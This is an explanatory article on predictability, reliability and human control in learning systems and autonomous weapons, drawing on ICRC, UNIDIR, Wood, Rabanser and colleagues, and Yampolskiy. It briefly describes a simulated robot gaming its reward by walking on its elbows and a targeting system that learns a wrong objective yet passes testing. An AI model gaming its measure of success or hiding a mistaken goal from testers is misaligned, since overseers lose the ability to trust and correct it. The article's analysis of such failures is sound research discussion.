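# Predictability of behaviour and predictability of outcome in learning systems and autonomous weapons

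## Learning systems, autonomous weapons and human control

The predictability of a machine is the extent to which people can say in advance what it will do or what will follow from using it. The subject has become contentious because of learning systems, which acquire their behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's instructions, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without waiting for a person's approval. These technologies overlap only in part, since many autonomous weapons do not learn and many learning systems are unrelated to war. But both raise the question of whether someone who starts a machine without knowing exactly what it will do still controls it and can fairly be held responsible for what happens.

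### Written rules and learned responses

A machine that acts on its surroundings works in a cycle in which sensors take in information, software processes it, and the machine acts. Rule-based systems and learning systems differ in where that software comes from.

In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives air defence as an example. Sensors detect an incoming object, and the program fires the weapon if the object's speed is within a certain range and it follows a certain trajectory. Anyone with the source code can, in principle, work out what the program will do with a given input. The rules may be elaborate. A navigation program may receive only a destination and compute the route itself, but it uses a method its designers specified.

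A learning system gets its responses from training on data or experience. Developers apply a learning procedure to training material to produce a model, which in a neural network consists largely of many numerical weights. The material may be examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", or unlabelled data that the procedure sorts into categories of its own. In reinforcement learning, the system has no fixed set of examples. It tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and the procedure strengthens those that score highly on a measure the developer has set. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, and recovering it from the weights is difficult. For this reason, the ICRC judges the outputs of learning systems to be much less predictable than those of rule-based systems. Real machines often combine both approaches. Self-driving cars in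 2019 generally used learned models to interpret camera images and written rules to decide how to drive.

Developers normally finish training a model and freeze its weights before it is used. The same input then gives the same output throughout the system's use, apart from any randomness the developers have built in. With in-service learning, which engineers call online learning, new data keep changing the model during use, so an input that produced one response in testing may produce another a month later. According to the ICRC, most civilian applications in 2019 kept training and use separate because combining them led to more errors and failures. The ICRC gives the example of a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that soon began expressing extremist views.

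Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, define a system as autonomous if it can change its internal state, meaning its configuration at a given moment, without another agent's direct intervention. Both rule-based and learning systems can meet this definition. An adaptive system can also change its transition rules, which determine how one state gives way to the next. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a warning from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research that a system that keeps learning while deployed is not the same system that inspectors verified.

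If a model is frozen, testers can be sure that users will receive the version they tested. But they have tested it on only a fraction of the inputs it may receive, and they may still not know what rule it follows.

### Safety-critical uses

Engineers call a task safety-critical if a system failure could kill or injure people or damage property. The term describes what the software is used for. Mistaking a person for a lamp post does little harm when an image classifier is sorting holiday photographs, but the same mistake in a moving car may be fatal. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian crossing the road after it failed to identify the person and did not brake. Developers can make such a system more sensitive to hazards, but it will then brake more often for hazards that do not exist, which has also caused accidents.

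Military air defence systems have to respond to incoming missiles within a very short time, and the ICRC notes that some have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. In war, an enemy also has strong reason to try to deceive the sensors, a problem mostly absent from city streets.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares what the sensors detect with a "target profile" and triggers a strike when the two match. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples of such profiles. Because the user does not choose a particular target, they do not know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or precisely when and where. With a remotely piloted drone, or a long-range missile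 aimed at a chosen building, a person decides these things before the attack, even if the missile takes an hour to arrive.

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations and found large differences. The British definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France described weapons with no human supervision and added that none yet existed. China's list of features included the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started. Definitions this narrow exclude most real weapons, so a government that uses one can promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up very little. The American and Red Cross definitions are based on what the weapon does and include systems that armed forces already use. Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Taddeo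 and Blanchard regard its omission from the others as serious because learning is a main source of unpredictability.

The functional approach has since gained ground in the treaty talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's group of governmental experts adopted a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair reported at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In an earlier session, also transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that the wording depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. The chair also distinguished between personnel identifying a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and personnel specifying only a class of targets and leaving the system to determine which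 members to attack. In the second case, the weapon remains within the characterization. The group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with learning separately, calling on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

Autonomous weapons do not require sophisticated software. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The autonomous weapons in service at the time generally ran on simple written rules. They attacked objects such as missiles, aircraft and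 radars, not people, mostly at sea or around military bases.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The V2U can reportedly use AI to find, select and strike targets with no operator involved. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a weapon did by itself. For example, some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating forces autonomously in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes this.

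### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on human control often ask where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine may search for targets and track them, but a person must authorise each attack. Some countries have border guns that pick out human targets autonomously but cannot fire until an operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation, or nobody can intervene. The American definition of autonomous weapons expressly covers "operator-supervised" weapons, so it includes those with a human on the loop.

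The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how an armed force chooses to run it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security reports that in practice the operator has had to make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that autonomy is compatible with control, because autonomy concerns what a system can do without intervention, and people may still decide how much control to keep over it.

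An on-the-loop supervisor needs a continuous grasp of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of intervening, such as a communication link. Even then, the ICRC warns, people tend to trust a machine too much when it usually works, and may come to feel that the machine bears the responsibility. A supervisor also needs some idea of what the system is about to do in order to judge when to step in, so supervision cannot simply replace predictability.

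People can also control the weapon before it starts by setting operating limits on its task, targets, area, time and environment. A weapon that may attack only incoming missiles, over open sea, for ten minutes can surprise its operators in far fewer ways than one that may search a city for a week.

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The Department of Defense applies a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The department told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical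 decisions.

### Responsibility and the rules of war

Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet two conditions to be morally responsible for something, and so open to praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. Someone who injures a bystander during a seizure does not deserve blame, because they could not control their movements. Nor does a cook who controls what they serve but does not know that a supplier has contaminated the food. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that these excuses fail if the person lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. Most philosophers treat the two conditions as distinct, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*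 mention a minority who consider knowledge part of control.

An unpredictable machine makes both conditions harder to meet. A commander who cannot tell what a weapon will strike does not know the consequences of launching it, and so cannot steer it away from a bad result. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes a similar worry in medicine, where a doctor may receive a cancer diagnosis from an AI system without knowing how the system reached it or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. If no one involved meets the conditions, there may be no human who can fairly be blamed for a harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

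The law of armed conflict also depends on what people can foresee, and it binds states and persons, not machines. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) outlines three of its rules that recur throughout the debate over autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

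Arguments about the predictability of learning systems and autonomous weapons depend on three questions. The first is whether unpredictability is a kind of unreliability, meaning a failure to do the intended job consistently, or whether a machine can behave in ways its users did not predict and still be reliable. The second is whether the predictability needed for moral control means knowing the process inside the machine, the particular actions it will take, or only the effects of using it. The third is what the answers imply for autonomous weapons, whose users may fully understand how a weapon works and still not know whom it will hit.

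## How unpredictability differs from unreliability

Unreliability and unpredictability often occur together, since a machine that keeps breaking down tends to do so unexpectedly, but either can occur without the other. A weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still kill someone its user did not expect it to kill. A vehicle can break down so regularly in the same conditions that its driver always expects it.

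### The Red Cross definitions

In its 2019 report on autonomy, the ICRC defined reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without malfunctions or unintended effects. It defined predictability more widely, as knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances and what effects will result. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task (process predictability). In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating the system in a particular situation (outcome predictability).

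An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable and still have unpredictable effects. A mine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable. Its mechanism is easy to understand, so it is also highly predictable in the narrow sense. Yet the soldier who buries it does not know who or what will set it off, or when. The ICRC blames this kind of unpredictability for the indiscriminate effects of mines in most places where armed forces have used them. Those effects led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

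The ICRC's other example is a loitering weapon that searches for radars. Even if it detects every radar signal of the type in its program, flies to the source, detonates, and attacks nothing else, its user does not know which radar it will strike, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. Better engineering would not remove this uncertainty for either weapon. A perfect fuse, for example, would make a mine more reliable but would not make its victims easier to foresee.

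The mine example does not quite fit the ICRC's own definition of reliability. If a reliable device must have no unintended effects, then a mine that kills a child has failed, and a type of mine that often does so is unreliable. The ICRC calls the mine reliable because it detonates under the right weight, which is a narrower sense of reliability in which a device only has to perform its specified function, whatever the consequences.

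A system can also be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects but fail often. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) describes a rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest, jams more often in a swamp, and may jam most in a sandy desert. A marine who knows this can take precautions, such as clearing sand from the breech.

### Rules, actions and effects

A machine's particular actions come between its internal rule and the effects of using it. The ICRC's two senses of predictability do not clearly separate this middle level. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, comes closer to describing it. As reproduced in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the standard describes predictability as enabling "reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output".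 An output is what the machine produces, such as a decision to fire, whereas the outcome also depends on who is standing near the target.

A person can know the rule a system follows without knowing which actions it will take. The owner of a mine knows that it will explode if a heavy enough person steps on it, but not whether anyone will. A person can also predict the outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. The ICRC compares reinforcement learning to a drop of water landing on top of an unfamiliar mountain. Anyone who understands gravity can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or arrival time.

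Some notation makes these relations more exact. Let B be the machine's behaviour, meaning all the actions it takes during one use. Let E be everything in the environment that affects the result, from the weather to the people who happen to pass. The outcome O depends on both:

O = f(B, E)

A user who is unsure of B and E can still work out how likely an outcome is, by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that produce it:

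P(O = o) = the sum of P(b, e) over every pair (b, e) for which f(b, e) = o

Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to take any of five routes to a depot. Anyone who names the route in advance will be wrong four times out of five. But if every route gets the robot to the depot by noon, its arrival by noon is certain. The outcome is predictable even though the behaviour is not, because all the possible behaviours lead to the same result. How predictable the outcome is depends on how finely the user describes it. If the user also cares whether the robot crosses a school playground, and only two of the routes cross one, that part of the outcome is uncertain.

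Now suppose the user knows the machine's rule perfectly. If r is a rule that determines the behaviour in each environment, then B = r(E), and the formula becomes:

O = f(r(E), E)

The only unknown left is E, but it may be a very large one. Suppose the owner of a mine believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the first person to set it off will be a soldier and a 40 per cent chance that it will be a villager. Only information about who uses the path will change these figures, so studying the fuse will not help. The ICRC likewise says that rule-based software in general produces a predictable output for a given input, but that the consequences of applying that output may not be predictable.

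A learning system adds uncertainty about r itself, because nobody wrote the rule down, and r may change between uses if the system keeps learning in service. In a swarm, each machine's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so small uncertainties can compound. The ICRC warns that swarms may behave in ways that one would not expect from any single member's program.

People can make outcomes more predictable by narrowing the range of possible behaviours or the range of possible environments. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates narrow the range of environments. Brookings compares two weapons that attack surface-to-air missile sites. The HARM, a homing missile that a person directs at a target, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and travel more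 than 300 miles, so it has over thirty times as long to encounter something unexpected. The setting matters as much as the duration. According to an ICRC (2023) article, the earliest loitering munitions mainly targeted radars, whereas later ones also attack people, including in populated areas.

Tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, show that behaviour and results can vary separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of 15 models five times on every test task. From one run to the next, the agents chose a similar mix of actions but in a different order. They also often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, so not every route they took worked. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more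 because these models have more ways of solving a problem.

### Frequent failures and unforeseeable failures

Suppose one delivery drone is rain-sensitive. It fails whenever it rains, which is on three days in ten, and never otherwise. Another drone is erratic. It fails once in a hundred flights on average, and nobody can predict when. If each drone flies once a day for a hundred days, the rain-sensitive drone will fail about thirty times and the erratic drone about once, so the erratic drone is much more reliable. But the owner of the rain-sensitive drone can avoid every failure by not flying it in the rain, whereas the owner of the erratic drone can avoid failure only by never flying it. Over a hundred flights, the erratic drone has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

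Over a hundred days, grounding the rain-sensitive drone means thirty missed deliveries, while flying the erratic drone means one crash on average. The rain-sensitive drone is therefore the better choice if a crash is more than thirty times as bad as a missed delivery. This is almost certainly true if the drone carries explosives, but may not be if it carries letters.

This advantage disappears if the owner cannot foresee the rain. If the forecast misses one wet day in ten, the rain-sensitive drone will crash three times in a hundred days, more often than the erratic one. For the rain-sensitive drone to crash less often, the forecast must predict more than 29 out of 30 wet days. In war, a regular pattern of failure may also help the enemy, who can wait for rain before attacking.

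*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a similar example with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, but their patterns of failure differ. One car does badly on winding roads and another in fog. The performance of two more depends on both conditions together, and the last two follow no simple pattern. The paper recommends finding each system's "validity envelope", the conditions in which people can predict that it will work, and using it only there. Used this way, even a system that often fails can be useful. Finding the envelope requires predicting only whether the journey will succeed, not every steering movement the car will make.

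The paper measures unpredictability by the smallest average error that any forecaster of a certain class can achieve. The class depends on the resources available, such as data, time and computing power. One suitable measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability that the forecaster gave to success and the actual result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who knows the weather can predict every failure of the rain-sensitive drone and has an error of 0. One who does not can do no better than give a 70 per cent chance of success each day:

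0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

The best forecast for the erratic drone is a 99 per cent chance of success on every flight, with an average error of about 0.01. The error is small only because crashes are rare, so by this measure the drone is highly predictable even though its owner cannot foresee any of them. A machine that always fails is likewise completely predictable, which is why *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability against performance.

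An average can still be useful to someone responsible for many flights. An insurer covering ten thousand flights by erratic drones can expect about a hundred crashes and set its premiums accordingly, but the owner of a particular drone cannot tell whether today's flight will be one of them. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that military autonomous systems face failures of this kind because the data they encounter in the field may differ from the data used in development and testing. Armed forces can be sure that such failures will occur but cannot anticipate them.

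Rabanser and colleagues address this problem by separating two tests of an agent's confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it states 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. If the erratic drone reported 99 per cent confidence before every flight, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help its owner decide when to fly. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of assistant tasks. The agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, so good discrimination would help a person decide whether to accept the work, but not whether to start the agent.

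Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without human review. A person using an assistant can catch a mistake before it takes effect.

### How the properties combine

The table below compares real devices, one animal and one simulated robot. In the ICRC's report, the robot's developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. "Reliable" in the table means consistent at the specified function. The reliability given for the mine and the loitering weapon is the ICRC's supposition, not a measured rate.

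| Case | Reliable? | Process known? | Actions foreseeable? | Outcome foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Only what it does under enough weight, not when | No: the victim is unknown |
| Anti-radar loitering weapon | Yes | Yes | Only what it does on detecting a signal | No: the target, time, place and bystanders are unknown |
| Rifle in a sandy desert | Less than elsewhere | Yes | More jams, but not on which shot | Largely |
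| Assault dog with its handler | Can be | No | Largely, by the handler | Depends on the setting |
| AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go | Yes, at winning | No | Not move by move | Yes: probably a win |
| Six-legged simulated robot | Yes, by its score | No | No | The score, but not the way of walking |
| Microsoft's 2016 chatbot | No | No | No | No |

People completely understand how the mine works but cannot foresee its outcome. They can predict that AlphaGo will probably win, even though they cannot follow its process. Understanding a mechanism is therefore not enough to predict its outcome, and is not always necessary. AlphaGo does have the advantage of a very small environment, since only legal moves can happen on a Go board.

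### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system will perform in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the field.

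Holland Michel's example is an autonomous drone that maps the inside of a tunnel network. The drone may have high technical predictability and be exceptionally reliable. But the people who launch it do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot know exactly what it will do there. According to Holland Michel, every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability of this sort, even if it never fails and people can reasonably anticipate the outcomes of its actions.

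Technical predictability is close to reliability but not the same. A drone that crashes on three flights in ten, in both testing and service, is technically predictable but unreliable. Operational predictability is easy to confuse with the ICRC's broad sense of predictability, because in both cases the uncertainty comes from the environment. But the mapping drone's operators are uncertain about when it will turn or stop, while they can be fairly certain of getting a map, which is the outcome they care about. If they armed the same drone and let it attack anyone it met, the unknown contents of the tunnels would determine who died. The new task would turn harmless uncertainty about behaviour into dangerous uncertainty about the outcome, even though the drone would navigate in the same way.

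### Correct results that nobody foresaw

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. They call the risks arising from a lack of it the "predictability problem". Most discussion of unpredictable machines concerns their mistakes, but they apply the term to correct results as well. A result that follows logically from how the system works is still unpredictable if people could not have foreseen it when they deployed the system.

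Taddeo and colleagues argue that a system may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, even with no errors in design or development. The six-legged robot is a mild example. It followed its instructions perfectly, since its feet never touched the ground, but its developers had presumably hoped for a robot that walked on its feet. Calling this a malfunction would be misleading, because the learning procedure worked as it was supposed to, but the developers' measure of success did not fully reflect what they wanted.

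A weapon that has learned the wrong objective could be both consistent and dangerous. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warns that such a system may still do well in testing, because the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions (CNAS, 2026). The error appears only when the learned and intended objectives call for different actions. If a targeting system has learned to attack the wrong things, making it more capable may just make it better at finding them. Testers who counted its successes would have judged it reliable without realising that it was reliably pursuing the wrong objective.

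Unforeseen results can also be welcome, as when a program finds a better solution than its developers knew of. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the UN weapons talks, Wallach (2016) defines predictability in a weapon as meaning that the anticipated behaviour will occur within the system's task limits and yield the intended result. A weapon that achieved its aim by a surprising route would not meet this definition, nor would one that did what its user expected and caused harm the user expected but did not intend. The definition describes what a commander would like from a weapon, but it combines foresight with success, which need to be assessed separately to identify which one is missing.

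### Predictability for different users

Wood argues that predictability depends on who is making the prediction, as well as on the machine and its environment. A dog's owner may know exactly how it will behave when a stranger has no idea, and an engineer may be able to give precise answers about a complex machine when a layperson can only guess. The mathematical definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* implies the same, because it measures unpredictability relative to the forecaster's resources. Someone with a good weather forecast can predict the rain-sensitive drone perfectly, but its behaviour will baffle anyone who has never noticed that rain affects it.

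Wood similarly thinks it better to ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task and user than to give it a single reliability score. For example, a trained marine with a rifle in the desert may achieve their aim more consistently than a novice in a laboratory, even though the rifle is more likely to jam in the desert. Wood therefore doubts that reliability assessments can support blanket conclusions about autonomous weapons. The ICRC also says that reliability and predictability depend on the environment and the task rather than being built into a design, and Wood adds the user's competence to these factors.

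Training can teach a user that a drone fails in rain, but it cannot reveal a pattern in the erratic drone's failures if there is none. Knowing how a mine works does not let a user predict who will next walk down the path. If a particular user did not foresee a harm, that does not settle whether they should have. On questions of liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* asks whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm.

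Wood also describes weapons that can predictably hit the wrong target. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source in their field of view and destroy it, and they cannot tell military transmitters from civilian ones. A missile fired into an area containing both may well hit a civilian transmitter. Wood denies that this makes the missile unreliable or that it has "gone rogue", because it followed its rule, and blames the people who negligently used it in the wrong place.

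The user in Wood's case knows both the rule and the relevant part of E, and so can foresee the bad outcome. This predictability gives the user enough information to decide not to fire, but it does not make the weapon safe to use.

### Whether a reliable system must be predictable

Wood claims that a system "must at least be predictable" for anyone to call it reliable. If people cannot predict what it will do in some situation, they can hardly call it reliable for use there. This seems to contradict the ICRC's position that a system can reliably carry out a function without having predictable effects.

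But they largely agree about the facts. Wood's anti-radiation missile and the ICRC's loitering weapon both home in on radio or radar signals, and Wood and the ICRC both regard such a weapon as consistent and its rule as easy to understand. Wood calls the missile predictable because someone who knows the rule and the situation can say what it will do. The ICRC calls the loitering weapon unpredictable in the broad sense because its user does not know what situation it will meet. Wood is asking about behaviour given E, and the ICRC about the outcome when E is unknown, so a weapon can easily be predictable in Wood's sense and unpredictable in the ICRC's.

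Wood does not mean that users must understand the process either. Wood says in a footnote that opaque AI systems, like assault dogs and human soldiers, may be highly reliable despite always having some potential for unpredictable action.

Whether Wood's claim is true depends on the meaning of "what the system will do". If the phrase means the system's particular actions, AlphaGo is a counterexample, since people could count on it to win but could not predict its moves. If it means only that the system will do its job, the claim is true but uninformative. Anyone who knows that a machine succeeds 99 times in 100 can predict success each time and will be right 99 times in 100. Known reliability therefore always gives some predictability, but only of success at the specified function. A user who knows that the mine reliably explodes under a certain weight cannot predict from this whose weight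 will set it off.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a broad quality with four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, whereas the ICRC treats it as narrower than predictability. Even with predictability included, a machine with a high score can still fail when people don't expect it to. Rabanser and colleagues score predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, so the erratic drone would get about 0.99 if it always reported 99 per cent confidence. Only their separate measure of discrimination would show that its owner cannot tell which flights will fail.

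Wood and the ICRC have a substantive disagreement about what a weapon's user can know. Wood holds the people who fired the missile into a mixed area responsible for a strike on a civilian transmitter, which assumes that they knew or should have known what was there. The ICRC worries that the user of a weapon that searches for its own targets may have no way of knowing. Wood's assumption is usually reasonable for a HARM that spends less than five minutes in the air after a person has directed it at a target. It is much less reasonable for a Harpy that searches for hours over hundreds of miles, because its user would have to know about every matching transmitter that might be switched on along the way and about the people near each one.

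## Proofs and experiments on foreseeing what a learning system will do

People have disagreed about whether they can foresee what a learning machine will do since at least 1960, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in.

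The main evidence came from checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out from the record of past games which weights best separate wins from losses, then plays on with those weights. According to Wiener, a program that had done this for 10 to 20 hours was clearly better at checkers than the person who wrote it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights, and often could not foresee its tactics.

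Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he warned that this might come too late because machines work so much faster than people. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they have no sense of their body's position. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might be bankrupted by a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

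Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from those by rules the programmer specified (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel still held this view two decades later. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to blaming computers for human failings.

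Samuel's claim was about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's was about whether people can know it in time. Both can be true. In a learning program, the rule r results from applying a learning procedure L to a body of data D:

r = L(D)

The programmer wrote L, but the result r depends on every game in D, and usually the only practical way to find r is to carry out the procedure. Similarly, someone can write a short program to calculate the millionth digit of pi without knowing the digit.

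Samuel's reply works well against the suggestion that machines have purposes of their own. It does not help the owner of the bottle factory, who was bankrupted by a machine that did exactly what it was programmed to do. Samuel would fairly blame the person who chose the goal, but that would not prevent the bankruptcy.

Some early researchers saw surprise as an advantage. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) describes how pattern recognition researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality, and in the early 1950s saw it as a way to handle situations nobody had foreseen.

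### Rice's theorem

If a learned rule is too complicated for a person to work through, a computer might be able to check it instead. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem stating that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites the theorem as closely related to the unpredictability of intelligent systems.

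To illustrate the proof, suppose someone had a perfect checker that could determine, for any program, whether it would ever issue the command "fire". Take any program, P, and build a new program that first runs P with all its commands blocked and then, if P finishes, issues "fire". The new program will issue "fire" if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program will eventually finish.

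Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. If there were such a method, a programmer could write a program that applied the method to its own code, then ran for ever if the method predicted that it would finish, and stopped if the method predicted that it would run for ever. Either way, the prediction would be wrong.

Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, and does not imply that any particular program is unpredictable. A program whose only instruction is to print "hold" will never issue the command "fire". Engineers can prove similar things about much more complicated programs, especially ones written to be easy to check. The theorem only rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful, since a cautious armed force could reject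 any program that got this answer.

The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and time. A real machine has limited memory, and so a limited number of internal states. If it returns to an earlier state without receiving any new input, it is in a loop, so in principle someone could run it until it stopped or repeated a state. A frozen neural network that labels images is simpler still, because it typically performs a fixed number of calculations on each image and then finishes, and someone could in principle test it on every possible image.

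In practice, nobody could check every possible input. There are about 10^24,082 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the universe. For real systems, the obstacle is the number of cases rather than Rice's theorem, and people can reduce that number, for example by restricting the inputs a machine may receive.

The theorem also cannot explain why learning systems are harder to predict than rule-based ones, because it applies equally to programs written by hand.

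A system's broad behaviour may be predictable even when nobody can predict its detailed behaviour without running it. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simulated grids in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. With some automata, the only way to find the state of every cell after a million steps is to run all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld predicted the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata by ignoring small-scale details.

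### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy's own argument is about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
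3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system.
4. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

This is at least partly right. Someone who could always predict a chess grandmaster's next move could play the same moves, and would therefore be as strong as the grandmaster.

But the argument depends on how the person makes the prediction. If the system truthfully announced its plans, a child could predict its next action by reading the announcement. An engineer with a second copy of the system could predict it by running the copy on the same inputs. Neither would become as smart as the system, so step 3 does not follow from step 2. The argument can work only if "predict" means working out the decision unaided, and the conclusion then applies much less to engineers, who have plenty of aids. A person might also need a year to work out what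 the system decided in a second. Few people would call the two equally smart, even though their decisions matched, and as Wiener pointed out, a prediction that arrives a year late is not much use.

The argument also shows only that a person will predict at least one decision wrongly, not how many they will get wrong or whether the mistakes will matter. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, but this does not follow from the proof. He also accepts that people may be able to make statistical predictions better than chance.

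Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict outcomes, which matters more for control. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who describes this odd combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes as typical of intelligence. A related idea, Vinge's Principle, implies that anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Yampolskiy also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligences if they knew what the superintelligences valued.

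Yampolskiy still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion needs a further premise, that at least one of the unpredictable actions might be dangerous, which is not true of moves on a Go board. Yampolskiy comes close to supplying the premise by arguing that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and that most of them have bad side effects. That may well be true of powerful systems acting in the world at large, but it is an empirical claim, not a logical truth. It also depends on what people count as the outcome, as with the delivery robot that might cross a playground.

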